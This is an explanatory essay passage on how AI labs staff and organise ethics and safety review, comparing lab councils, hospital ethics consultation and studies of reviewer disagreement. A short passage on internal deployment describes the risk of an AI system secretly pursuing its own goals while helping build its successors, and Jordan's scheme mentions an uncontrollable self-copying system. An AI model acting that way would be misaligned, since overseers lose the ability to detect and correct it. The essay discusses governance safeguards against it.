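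The 2026 advertisement puts more weight on experience, and Google DeepMind seems to have wanted someone who had already done the job elsewhere. It asked for a bachelor's degree "or equivalent practical experience" and five years of work on AI ethics and safety. Candidates also had to have led assessments of ethical questions from start to finish. Experience with technical AI models was only "preferred", although the work described still requires technical knowledge.

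There cannot be many of those people, because someone with five years of experience in June 2026 would have started in 2021, when Rismani and Moon were struggling to find postings at all. Many of the managers they interviewed had solved the problem by hiring people from different disciplines and training them on the job. That seems more realistic than looking for one person who understands machine learning, biology, law and how executives will react. It only works if team members help with one another's cases, because a reviewer working alone may not realise that a project raises a biological question and so won't consult the team's biologist.

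### The philosophers

In the summer of 2026, the press reported that AI labs were hiring philosophers. Much of the coverage followed an article by Benjamin Sutherland in The Economist. According to the University of Richmond's summary of that article, *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), some students received job offers before graduating. In NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), Sutherland said labs wanted help making models reason better and, above all, making them safer. He thought the philosophers held fairly senior positions, and said they wrote the "constitutions" that set out how a model should behave.

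Sutherland told an interviewer that he had not been able to get good numbers on how many philosophers the labs were hiring. People often cite unemployment rates instead. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* quotes The Economist's finding that 7% of computer science graduates in the United States were unemployed in 2024, compared with 5.1% of philosophy graduates. Philosophy graduates go into all sorts of work, so these rates show very little about hiring at AI labs.

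The labs appear to employ few philosophers. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, listed four people at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind in March, and added one more at Anthropic in July. The list is incomplete, as its author admits, but even three times as many people would not make this a new career path. According to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed the rules for ChatGPT. He may have been counting people the company only consulted.

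Not all philosophers were impressed. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) called The Economist's article "amusing", criticized its lack of figures and pointed out that there are still far more people with philosophy PhDs than jobs for them. In a comment on the Daily Nous list, someone about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance wrote that most jobs at AI firms required hands-on programming. This is one person's experience, but it fits what Rismani and Moon found in the postings.

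Most of the philosophers in the news are not reviewers. The best-documented example is Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, whom The Guardian profiled in June 2026. Gabriel was a 33-year-old political philosopher who divided his time between teaching and international development work when a friend told him to apply to DeepMind in 2017 (Baird, 2026, *There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?*). For a while he was the only philosopher at any leading AI lab, according to TNW's summary of the profile, *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*.

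Gabriel's job was to anticipate the ethical consequences of what his colleagues were building, and he has done this largely through research. In a 2020 paper he argued that it is hard to make a machine follow a set of values, but harder to choose those values when people disagree deeply about them. He and his team later wrote a 267-page report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. They argued that the developer and the rest of society also have a stake in what an agent does, so it is not enough for the agent to obey its user. For instance, an assistant that learns to flatter people may please its users but serve them badly.

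A reviewer could turn that idea into a list of questions about a new assistant. A researcher can spend months studying how much an assistant should flatter people and conclude that the question is still open, but a reviewer has to make a recommendation about one product before it launches.

Some philosophers do work that is closer to review. According to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*, one at Google DeepMind runs "moral imagination" workshops that help engineers turn ethical concerns into specific changes. Reviewers' duties also include workshops. Readers of Daily Nous mentioned a philosophy PhD student who leads responsible AI at Microsoft. Other philosophers do work that is further from review. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who does some consulting for AI firms, described giving a model a moral dilemma, pressing it on the weak points in its argument, and writing up how well it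 reasoned.

### Useful, or for show?

There is also a reasonable case for hiring philosophers as reviewers, because they are used to spotting hidden assumptions and some disagreements in a review are about ethical theory. Suppose a project team wants to build a chatbot that imitates a user's dead relatives. One reviewer thinks this kind of deception is wrong however much people like it (a deontological view). Another asks whether it does grieving people more good than harm (a consequentialist view). They could spend weeks collecting data on users' wellbeing without getting closer to agreement, because the data only matter to one of them. Someone with training in ethics should notice this in the first meeting.

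In experiments, philosophers' moral judgements also shifted with the wording of a dilemma, so their training does not make them neutral judges.

Critics suspect that the labs mainly want to look responsible, a charge often called "ethics-washing". The Week collects several versions of it. According to Wired, hiring philosophers lets a company make a public show of commitment to safety and suggests that its models are so advanced that serious people need to think about them. Even philosophers who can study whatever they like work for a company that answers to its investors. The Atlantic added that philosophy takes careful thought, while the AI industry moves at a frantic pace.

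The Guardian's profile credits Gabriel's work as part of the reason Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, a real change to a product that an enormous number of people use. But the profile also notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described the race between AI companies as "wartime", which doesn't favor slow reflection. Google also probably gave up little by stopping its models from posing as humans. Stronger evidence of influence would be a case in which a lab followed a philosopher's advice even though it had to give up a lot, and the public accounts of Gabriel's work do not describe one.

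Helen King, who sets Google DeepMind's strategy on responsible AI, compared the lab to a knife maker, who cannot control how people use a knife but can cover the blade and warn them, according to TNW. A lab can do more than this comparison suggests. If it runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse after release and cut off a customer. It can also decide not to build a particular model.

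The philosophers may still be sincere. A company can hire an excellent philosopher for bad reasons, and the philosopher may still do some good. Oisín Keohane, who teaches philosophy at Dundee, gave a sensible answer when The Irish Times asked him whether philosophy could make AI ethical: "Anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it" (University of Dundee, *From Dundee to Claude's constitution*, 2026).

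### Is reviewing a profession?

Doctors have a common goal, a long ethical tradition and a licence they can lose. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contrasts this with the AI industry, which follows market demand and has no general licensing system. The paper is mainly about the people who build AI, but much the same applies to reviewers.

Rismani and Moon found nothing like an AI ethics manager in O\*NET, the US government's database of 923 occupations, and little that fitted in its European counterpart, which lists 3,008. Their interviewees had often created their own jobs or were the first to hold them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of people who work on AI ethics in American companies, reports that the teams are so new and small that contractors and volunteers do a significant part of the work.

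The practitioners disagreed about whether the job would last. Some told Rismani and Moon that everyone in a company would eventually take responsibility for the ethics of AI, which would make specialists less necessary. Many others thought companies would still need dedicated staff. The second group seems more likely to be right, because some project teams think little about ethics unless someone makes them.

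Ethics and safety reviewers are more like hospital ethics consultants than like doctors. These consultants help when patients, families or staff are uncertain or in conflict about care, for example when relatives disagree about whether to keep an unconscious patient on a ventilator. Like reviewers, they join a case that someone else is responsible for and have to help people with different priorities reach a decision.

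Healthcare ethics consultants have gone much further in defining their work. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities publishes *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*, now in its third edition, which sets out what good practice requires. The consultants also have a code of ethics, and Tarzian and Wocial describe its history in *A Code of Ethics for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*. Since the late 2010s, consultants have been able to earn a certificate, the HEC-C (Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified).

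To get the HEC-C, a consultant needs more than two years of education after high school, more than two years of work experience and a passing exam score, according to O*NET OnLine's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C)*. Consultants renew it every five years through further training. The society based the exam on a 2017 study of what consultants do, according to Relias Media's *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults*. Rismani and Moon's study could serve as a first draft of a similar study for AI, although somebody would need to update it and focus it on reviewers.

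AI reviewers have no certificate as well established. Google DeepMind doesn't ask for one in any of its three advertisements. *AI Certification* (2021) lists some early programmes for individuals, including a Finnish course for the general public, but a course about AI does not test whether someone can lead a review. The IAPP, the association for privacy staff, now offers a certificate in AI governance to people who pass an exam.

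That last option may become more common. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), an analysis of 1,143 American privacy job postings, found that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs. If they keep doing so, a privacy qualification could become the usual way into AI review. That would be an odd way for a research lab to hire, since knowing the law on personal data does not help anyone judge whether protein predictions could be misused.

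### Would a certificate help?

Outsiders can rarely see a lab's reviews, so they can't tell whether the reviewers are any good. A certificate would give them and future employers at least some evidence. It would also give newcomers a clearer idea of what to learn. They now have to guess how much programming a philosopher needs, or how much ethics an engineer needs.

A shared code could also protect reviewers from their employers. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) makes this argument about developers. A developer who refuses to build something harmful has to worry that the company will find someone more willing. If all developers followed the same code and belonged to a national register, as doctors do, the replacement would refuse too. The same could apply to a reviewer who refuses to soften an assessment.

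A professional code for reviewers would have force only if a law or a regulator required a qualified person to carry out the review. Without that requirement, a lab could respond to stubborn reviewers by employing fewer of them, whereas a hospital cannot legally replace its doctors with people who have no licence.

Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) proposes licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as face recognition for the police. But it also warns that professional codes draw attention to badly behaved individuals and away from companies and their business models. A lab could hire only certified reviewers, overrule them whenever a launch was at stake, and still advertise their certificates. This seems to me the most serious objection to certification, because what reviewers can achieve depends so heavily on their employer.

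Experienced people may also resent having to prove themselves. Felicia Cohn, a bioethics director at the American health company Kaiser Permanente, acknowledged in Relias Media's *Certification Now Possible for Clinical Ethics Consultants* that senior hospital ethicists might feel their years of practice made an exam unnecessary, but said the HEC-C certificate would give them evidence of their expertise. That is fair, but the certificate may not matter much to hospitals. *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* reported, when just over 300 people had it, that it was still unclear how far hospitals considered it when hiring.

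An exam for AI reviewers would also date quickly, because the technology changes so fast that some of the questions would soon be wrong or irrelevant. Making it a strict entry requirement could shut out people like the self-taught managers in Rismani and Moon's study. A voluntary certificate would not shut them out unless employers began to require it.

An exam is also a poor way to test the hardest parts of the job, such as getting a reluctant engineer to talk or keeping an awkward caveat in a summary. Before the HEC-C, hospital ethicists tried having consultants submit portfolios of their past cases to trained raters. Portfolios would suit AI reviewers better than an exam, because raters could see how they had handled weak evidence and disagreement. But labs keep their assessments confidential, so a reviewer applying for a new job may have no past work to show, even after years of experience.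 A lab could fix this fairly easily by removing the commercial secrets from a few old assessments and letting outside raters read them.

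## How is review divided between staff and committees?

Few reviewers know machine learning, biology and law well enough to handle every case alone, so a lab has to decide whether to give each case to one reviewer, a small team or a full committee. Nobody seems to have counted how often AI labs choose each option. American hospitals face the same choice when a doctor or a family asks for ethics advice, and researchers surveyed them about it in 1999–2000 and again in 2017–18.

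### One consultant, a small team or a committee

*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports the second survey. The researchers drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, deliberately including more of the large ones, and looked for the person most involved in ethics consultation at each. People at 462 hospitals took part, and 372 of them also answered the long online questionnaire. Fox had also led the first survey and reused some of its questions, so the two surveys can be compared.

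| | One consultant | Small team | Full committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that mostly used it, 2000 | 9% | 68% | 23% |
| Hospitals that mostly used it, 2017–18 | 18.6% | 65.1% | 16.3% |
| Average share of cases, 2017–18 | 25.5% | 52.5% | 21.9% |
| Share of cases in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds | 19.1% | 53.9% | 26.9% |
| Share of cases in hospitals with 500 beds or more | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.5% |
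| Share of cases in major teaching hospitals | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.4% |

In both surveys, small teams usually handled the cases, and a typical case involved four people. Most hospitals used more than one arrangement, though about 41% handled every case the same way.

The biggest change was the move from committees to single consultants, and workload probably explains much of it. Between the two surveys, the estimated number of cases a year in American hospitals rose from 35,000 to 68,000, while the number of people handling them fell from 29,000 to 27,000. Almost all the growth was in hospitals with 400 beds or more. The largest hospitals now average about 75 cases a year, and the smallest fewer than two. A committee can easily meet twice a year to discuss a patient, but few doctors and nurses could spare the time to meet every five days.

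The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, compares the three arrangements in a guide for their ethics staff. A single consultant is the quickest and cheapest, but has to know everything the case requires and has no one to notice their personal biases. The VA therefore recommends this arrangement only for the most straightforward cases and the most skilled consultants.

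A committee of 6 to 20 people brings more kinds of expertise. It also takes a lot of staff time and responds slowly, and its members may become complacent because each assumes someone else is responsible. Patients can find so many professionals intimidating. The VA would still use a committee for cases that might set a precedent or end up in court or in the news, and in hospitals with few cases or little ethics expertise.

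The small team is a compromise. Its members can be chosen to suit the case, and they can divide the work, with one visiting the patient and reporting back to the rest. The team is slower than one person and has fewer checks than a committee.

The survey results fit this advice fairly well. Small hospitals, which have few cases and few specialists, use committees the most. Hospitals with at least 500 beds had an average of 1.6 people with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 in hospitals with fewer than 300 beds, so the larger hospitals have more people they can trust to work alone. But consultants in major teaching hospitals handle nearly half of their cases alone, and it seems unlikely that half of the cases there are straightforward.

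The bioethics profession seems to have accepted the decline of the committee. In its draft of new standards, the American bioethics society ASBH describes consultation as generally done by a small team or an individual, with no mention of the full committee.

A committee can still check cases after staff have handled them. The University of Washington's *Ethics Committees and Consultation* recommends that hospitals routinely discuss completed consultations at a later committee meeting, whether one person or several handled the case. It also describes services in which two or three people are on duty each month. An AI lab could similarly let reviewers close low-risk cases alone and have the committee reread some of them every month. This would take far less time than discussing every case in advance, but the committee's check would come too late for anything the lab could not undo, such as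 publishing a model's code.

None of this shows which arrangement gives the best advice, because Fox and colleagues asked hospitals how they worked but did not compare the quality of the results. Most of the hospitals don't know either, since only 19% had a formal process for evaluating their consultations, down from 28% in 2000. Small teams may be popular simply because they are convenient.

Hospital consultants also have less power than some lab committees. On average, they recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases and described a range of acceptable ones in 50%. The patient, the family or the doctors then made the decision. A lab has no patient to make the final choice, so it has to settle who decides when reviewers and the project team disagree.

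### Google DeepMind's councils

In 2022 DeepMind sent its cases, including research papers, to a full committee, the Institutional Review Committee, which met every two weeks. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, its members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff, and the experts rotated.

Rotation spreads the work and lets more of the staff learn how review works. But a project may come back six months later to people who missed the first discussion, so the reviewer's written record matters more. DeepMind's account omits how many people attended a meeting and whether they voted. The committee "endorsed" the release of AlphaFold, but it is unclear whether the project team could have gone ahead without that endorsement.

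The committee's successor, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), is co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Google DeepMind describes the RSC as judging work against Google's AI Principles and "advising and partnering with" the teams. Reviewers prepare the cases and the council discusses them. The word "advising" suggests that the council doesn't formally make the decision, but a team would find it hard to ignore advice from the chief operating officer.

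A second body, the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, deals with extreme risks from powerful future systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads it. The council works closely with the RSC, but the company's description does not cover when a case moves from one to the other or what happens if they disagree. For example, a project that automates laboratory experiments could plausibly belong to either.

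In February 2026 Google described its governance differently. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while products built on those models go through central risk reviews and several other forums. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its job is much broader than that of Legg's similarly named council, and includes spreading the benefits of AGI and supporting ambitious science.

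The RSC does not appear in that description of the forums, but it probably still exists. Google DeepMind's job advertisement from June 2026 told applicants that they would present projects to the RSC, and King was still vice president for responsibility when she signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

The most likely explanation is that the RSC advises on research, projects and partnerships, while the Launch Review forum decides whether to release a model. If so, reviewers bring their cases to a council that does not approve the company's most important releases. Google's description of the forum does not list its members, so outsiders cannot tell whether any reviewers sit on it or whether it has to read their assessments.

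### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI is clearer about who decides. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers severe risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. Staff write up what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, examines these reports and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

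One advantage of this arrangement is that an executive who rejects the group's advice is clearly responsible for what follows, whereas a committee of 15 people can spread the blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. But this only works if somebody records the advice and the board sees it, because otherwise few people will know that the executive overruled the group.

At Anthropic, one person serves as the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, staff report on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and the company collects comments from inside and outside. The officer, unlike OpenAI's group, then decides with the chief executive whether the safeguards are good enough.

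Other companies rarely describe such a role. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Most of the frameworks also left it unclear who could make the final decision or veto it.

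Companies could fix this more easily than most of their other weaknesses, because writing down who has a veto requires no new research. A company that adopted the best governance practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. However, the scores only measure written commitments. A company may have a powerful risk officer who doesn't appear in its framework, or its framework may include a risk officer whom everyone ignores.

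These frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, so a lab needs another process to catch a product that is a bad idea but poses no catastrophic risk.

Microsoft's process addresses more ordinary harms. Its Office of Responsible AI writes the company-wide rules, and staff inside the product divisions help project teams follow them. Teams have to report any "sensitive use" to the central office. A use is sensitive if the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The project team and its local advisers supply the details, the office's Sensitive Uses staff review them, and the office can impose extra requirements.

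Microsoft has also published some numbers, which is unusual. According to its May 2024 transparency report, the Sensitive Uses programme had received more than 900 cases since 2019, including 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. More than 400 people at the company worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time.

Three hundred cases a year is about six a week, too many for a full committee to discuss properly. Microsoft therefore resembles a large hospital, where specialists handle most cases in small groups. This arrangement depends heavily on local staff, who have to recognise a sensitive use before anyone at the centre can review it. The figures give the number of cases that arrived, but not how many should have arrived and didn't, or how many the office turned down.

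### What people on the inside say about review boards

Company documents describe how a committee is supposed to work. The best source for an account from people who deal with one is *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024). The paper uses "algorithm review board" to mean an internal committee that oversees how an organisation develops and uses algorithms, including AI. None of the organisations in the study used that name.

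The researchers contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 between July and September 2023. Eight worked in industry and three each in universities, government and nonprofits. The researchers wanted people who worked directly with AI or data science, and avoided managers and marketing staff who might know the official process but not use it. Eight of the 17 said their organisation had a board.

| Sector | Who sits on the board | Who decides | When it meets |
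|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, people from industry and nonprofits | Board only advises | Every three months |
| Technology | At least one technical person and one who studies technology's social effects | Board only advises | When a release requires it |
| Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist or director | Majority vote | When a release requires it |
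| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and medicine | Unanimous vote | Monthly |
| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operations leader, with others as needed | The two chairs | Monthly, and when a release requires it |
| Health | Clinicians | Board only advises | Members review separately |
| Finance (two boards) | Staff responsible for model risk, with help from data scientists | Consensus | Members review separately |

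Five of the eight boards could stop an algorithm, and all five were in health or finance. Those industries already had regulators and risk departments, so a new board could adopt an existing process and some of its authority. The only board at a technology company could not make decisions and reviewed only the documentation.

How hard it is to get a project through a review committee depends largely on how the committee decides. If approval must be unanimous, a single worried lawyer can stop a project, but under a majority vote that lawyer needs half the board to agree. If the chairs decide, the other members only advise. A lab that announces a "review committee" without explaining how it decides has therefore revealed very little about how difficult approval is.

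Some boards had 12 or more members, and two interviewees from boards of this size said each review went to a subcommittee of three or four. In most hospitals, too, a small team does the work of the full committee. Another board used to have every developer present a report in person, but finding a time when everyone was free became too difficult, so members now read the reports separately.

Review times varied widely. One finance company could approve a low-risk model almost instantly but took between two weeks and a month to approve a complex one. At one health organisation, the whole process could take more than a year if the algorithm worked with patients' electronic records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. An AI lab that releases a new model every few months could not use the health organisation's process without completely changing its business.

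Five boards relied on volunteers. Two had more volunteers than they needed, but a third struggled to get reviews back on time because its members' other work came first. At the other three boards, reviewing was part of somebody's job. That seems safer for a lab, where a volunteer's manager may be waiting to launch the project under review.

Four interviewees worked in organisations where one senior person could approve algorithms, though three of them were in organisations that also had a board. They liked the speed and the clear responsibility. Much as the VA worried about the single consultant, the interviewees worried that one person might know too little, have too much to do or have a conflict of interest. They also worried that everything would stall when that person left.

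When the researchers asked what made internal oversight succeed, ten interviewees mentioned fitting it into the organisation's existing processes. Six mentioned support from leaders, and six mentioned developers who were open to review. One interviewee's view, as the researchers paraphrase it, was "If your boss cares, you care." The most common obstacle was money, which 13 people mentioned. Seven interviewees said their organisations saw oversight as a loss because it slowed development. Six thought it was hard to enforce responsibility, especially where the board could not stop a project.

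These are opinions about what works, and the study could not test them. Almost nobody could say how to define success. Some boards counted reviews and approvals, but a board that approves 200 algorithms may be efficient or careless. Two people wanted to count the mistakes that reviewers caught before release. That would be more useful, although a board could inflate the count by calling every small correction a mistake.

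Hadley and colleagues sometimes conclude more than their evidence supports. For example, they conclude that frequent meetings are not a hallmark of success because none of the boards regularly met more than once a month. Without a measure of success, they can show only that frequent meetings are uncommon. DeepMind's committee met about twice as often as any of these boards, but it isn't known whether this improved its reviews.

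The sample may also make boards look more popular than they are. The researchers found some interviewees at a conference on fairness in AI, where people tend to favour more oversight. Seven of the nine people without a board thought one would be promising for their organisation, but people often view a committee more favourably before they have served on it.

### Designs on paper

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes a new committee based on the kinds that American research institutions already have. These existing committees review research on human subjects, animals, and hazardous biological material. Jordan thinks the last kind, called biosafety committees, are the best model because they deal with the most uncertain science. The United States had 1,362 registered biosafety committees in September 2019.

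Biosafety rules sort organisms by how much harm they could do and whether a treatment exists. Jordan proposes four similar groups for AI. A program that adjusts a game to the player is in group 1 because it threatens nobody's welfare. Group 4 covers systems that could do irreparable damage and that nobody yet knows how to regain control of, such as a superintelligent system that can copy itself.

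The group then determines the level of review. A classroom demonstration on a computer with no network connection needs no review. Researchers with a group 1 project only have to notify the committee before they start. An early test of a group 2 system needs the committee's approval, even if no people are involved. Some trials with volunteers also need approval from the committee that protects human subjects and advice from a new national committee. The most dangerous projects, and any system that its developers release without a reliable way to switch it off, go through both local and national review.

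Jordan's local committee would have at least seven members with expertise in AI, including one person from the community with no ties to the institution. The company committees in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study had no such member. She would also add a member to speak "for" AI systems as they become more capable, much as vets speak for laboratory animals. The committee would judge only the risk of harm from a particular project, not whether AI research is worthwhile.

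The main advantage of this design is that researchers know in advance what kind of review to expect. Fixed categories should also make decisions more consistent than those of the committees that protect human subjects. A local committee could send a case that alarms it to national review.

The categories themselves are less convincing. Group 2 contains both autocorrect, which may make people worse at spelling, and diagnostic software that may make doctors worse at diagnosis, even though a doctor's mistake can kill someone. General-purpose models are an even bigger problem. A biology lab usually knows which virus it is working with before an experiment starts, but an AI lab may not know what a large language model can do until it has trained and tested it. The same model can also help one user with a poem and another with a cyberattack. The lab would have to sort the project again after each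 round of tests.

The national committee would also need a law, a budget and the cooperation of companies that regard their research as secret. Jordan points out that drug companies protect their commercial interests while registering clinical trials in public databases, but they register those trials because they are required to.

Schuett and colleagues take a more flexible approach in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*. They go through five choices that a company has to make, without recommending one committee for every company. The choices are what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it gets. The list is useful because a bad choice on one item can undermine a good choice on another. For example, a board whose decisions are binding can't do much if the company chooses which cases it sees.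 A board outside the company may be harder to control, but it depends on the company for information.

Both designs are easiest to apply to a project with a clear starting point or a planned release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) are concerned about the period in between, when labs use their most advanced systems before outsiders can. Labs may never release some of these systems. In 2024, Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. A lab that reviews a model only before launch could have been relying on it for months by then.

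One proposal aims to guard against two dangers. A system might secretly pursue its own goals while helping to build its successors, or a company might gain enormous power from its private systems without the public noticing. The proposal calls for labs to test a system for signs of secret goals before staff start using it, set rules for who may use it and for what, and share information about it with selected staff and government agencies.

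Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together these would oversee decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety policies through technical monitoring and human review. The proposal draws on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which also restrict who can handle a substance before it reaches the market.

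Splitting the work between a team and a board makes particular sense for internal use, which has no launch date. Staff may give a system access to more computers on Monday and let it run experiments unsupervised by Friday. Somebody has to check the records every day, which a board that meets every two weeks cannot do. The board could set the limits and hear cases in which the team wants to withdraw a system that the rest of the company depends on. Such requests would be unpopular, partly because engineers hurrying to finish the next model would lose the tool too.

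## How much do individual judgements differ, and what does combining them fix?

A committee takes far more staff time than a single reviewer, and the usual justification is that several people correct one another's biases. That works only if they judge the same case differently and make different mistakes. People certainly judge differently, but it is harder to establish whether their mistakes differ.

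### The same study, sent to several ethics committees

For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same application to 12 British research ethics committees, whose members did not know about the comparison. The application was for a real trial with premature babies who needed blood transfusions. Some doctors stop a baby's milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knew which was safer. The trial would randomly assign babies to one practice or the other. Parents would get a two-page explanation, and their baby would take part unless they opted out.

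Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because of the opt-out, which one of them called "recruitment without consent". Another committee had also thought the opt-out unethical, but changed its mind when the researchers sent more evidence. The committees also disagreed about the two-page explanation. One wanted it rewritten to cover everything in the official guidance, while another found it too long and complex. But all 12 accepted the trial's use of electronic patient records.

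Gale and colleagues found the three rejections concerning, but they had designed the trial and believed in the opt-out. A committee that insists on a parent's explicit agreement is not necessarily wrong. The committees were also volunteers, and only 27 of the 88 invited agreed to take part in the comparison.

England's Health Research Authority, which oversees these committees, runs similar exercises. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of them. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine asked for changes or more information and six rejected it. The committees raised 130 different points, only eight of which were raised by more than half of the committees. In the other exercise, 20 committees considered a study of sleeping boxes for newborn babies, and five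 rejected it.

These committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers, so some rejections might have become approvals in a real review. Those conditions don't explain why the committees noticed such different problems. Each committee can have up to 18 members, who discuss a study before giving an opinion. The result can therefore depend on which committee reviews the study, even when a large group has discussed it.

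This is the evidence on disagreement that comes closest to the work of a lab's review committee, which also reads a proposal, discusses it and attaches conditions. The main difference is that research ethics committees have had decades to settle their rules on consent and risk. AI reviewers have fewer settled rules, so they probably disagree more. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* offers a hint of this. It describes "fundamental disagreements" among American ethics board experts about how risky it is to do research that uses only existing data, as much AI research does. After reading the others' anonymous comments, one expert was "surprised at how many respondents had no concerns."

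### Grant proposals, AI papers and chatbot answers

Much of the evidence on individual reviewers comes from science funding. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They compared the scores and written comments that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality in either. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that one of the researchers said each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned weaknesses into a score.

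Researchers often measure agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the applications. It runs from 0 to 1, and Pier and colleagues estimated it at 0. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that all 25 applications had won funding. Reviewers can agree that a good proposal is better than a bad one much more easily than they can agree on how to rank 25 good ones. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, the same team estimated a single reviewer's reliability at about 0.4 across all 72 applications to one biomedical programme, good and bad.

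The objection is sound, but it gives an AI lab little reassurance. If staff handle the easy cases themselves, the committee sees mostly the difficult ones, where reviewers are least likely to agree.

Reliability improves only slowly as more reviewers' scores are averaged. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analysed reviews of 48 NIH proposals by 412 scientists. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reliability would probably be higher across a full range of proposals, because all 48 eventually won funding, half of them only after revision.

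In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Far more depended on the particular application. Retraining or replacing a few eccentric reviewers would therefore probably do little to reduce disagreement. Reviewers chosen for subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

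In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of them, and that only half of the papers presented at the conference would have been the same with a different committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that when the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about roughly 35%. These reviewers had the technical knowledge that a lab's reviewers need, but they were judging scientific merit rather than possible harm.

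Two studies of chatbots are closer to safety work. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. The reliability of a single rating was 0.27, and it fell to 0.09 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, largely because they followed different clinical approaches. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), which covers diabetes advice, the reliability of one clinician's rating of overall quality was also about 0.27. Averaging three clinicians' ratings raised it to 0.53.

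A lab that asks only one doctor whether a model's medical answers are safe therefore gets a rather weak measurement. But rating single answers is a small part of a review, and three raters are too few to show how much experts disagree in general.

### Philosophers and the wording of the question

Training in ethics may not make people's judgements steadier. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. In one pair of dilemmas, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. You can save them either by switching the car to a side track, where it will kill one person, or by pushing a man in front of it. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions equally bad.

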